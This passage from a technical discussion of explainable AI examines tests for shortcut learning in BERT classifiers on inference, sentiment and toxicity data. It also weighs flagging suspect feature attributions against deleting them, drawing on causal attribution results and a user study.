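The pattern with the strongest correlation in the data was the only one that failed the test for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some of the confirmed patterns did. The pattern also occurs in only 1 percent of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm it.

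Better evidence that BERT relied on shared words comes from HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which that shortcut gives wrong answers. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT using the confirmed patterns to discourage shortcuts, and its accuracy on HANS rose by as much as 12.58 points, to about 65 percent.

On film reviews, the test confirmed none of the 13 sentiment-word patterns it could check, and the average changes were below 1 point. BERT may still rely on words such as "superb", because the test detects dependence on particular wording rather than on meaning. The rewriting has to preserve the sentiment, so it replaces one favourable expression with another, and the prediction should stay the same if BERT recognises both.

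On a dataset of online comments, the test confirmed all ten patterns for both classifiers. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by about 67. A classifier that treats the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity is clearly using a shortcut, but an insult may be what makes a comment toxic. The test can establish that a classifier responds to a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should respond to it.

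The measured effects also depend on the quality of the rewriting. In an audit of 100 rewritten texts, 94 still had the correct label. A rewrite can change more than the pattern, and the method often removes several patterns together, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of any one of them. The method also cannot find shortcuts that cannot be written as a short program, such as a topic or a style.

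UNMASK shows how filtering altered inputs can help expose a shortcut. Its check on meaning rejects unsuitable rewrites, much as a domain rule rejects impossible applicants. The check does not reject a pattern for being an implausible cause, because UNMASK is designed to investigate such patterns.

### Flagging instead of deleting

An explanation could keep a suspect attribution and give the reason for doubting it. The reason matters because an attribution that is wrong about causes in the world can still accurately describe what the model does.

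Cheng and colleagues study when a model's response to a feature shows that the feature causes the real outcome. They change a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1, keep the other features fixed, and average the change in the prediction over a dataset. They prove that this average is non-zero only for direct causes of the real outcome, provided that the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, the data reflect the causal structure, and the features include every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects.

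If some causes are missing from the data, other features can also have a non-zero average. Cheng and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen and show that a simple test detects two of them. If a feature is statistically independent of the outcome, it is not a direct cause or a stand-in for one. But the model does respond to the feature, so deleting its score would remove a false claim about the world and introduce a false one about the model. A flag could instead mark the feature as one that the model uses but that is independent of the real outcome.

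The table applies the same idea to three earlier examples.

| Attribution | Without the filter | With the filter | Possible flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, in the lending model with $c=0$ | 1/6 | 0 | The score depends on unemployed high earners, whom a rule excludes. |
| $x_2$, in the model that returns $x_1$ | 0 | 0.45 | The model does not use this feature, but it correlates with one that the model uses. |
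| The watermark on 80 percent of dogs | 0.50 | deleted | An expert considers this irrelevant. Compare photographs with and without it. |

When a filter excludes inputs, the flag requires calculating the scores twice, once with the filter and once without it, because the excluded inputs can affect every feature's score. For abductive explanations, the algorithm in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* already does part of this work. It can list the mined rules that an explanation depends on, and an explanation that depends on none of them holds for every input.

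No study seems to have compared flagging with deleting, but the user study by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that people may not be able to act on a warning without a way to check it. Among people who saw SmoothGrad maps, the defective model's median rating was 3 whether or not they had been warned about possible shortcuts. That warning was general, whereas a flag would name a feature and a reason, but too many flags could make readers ignore them all.

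A flag is therefore more useful if it leads to a test. In the dataset where 80 percent of dog photographs have a watermark, an analyst can remove the watermark from some of them and see whether the classifier still recognises the dogs. If every dog photograph in the data has one, she should collect new dog photographs that have no watermark, because removing the watermark digitally might leave traces that affect the prediction.
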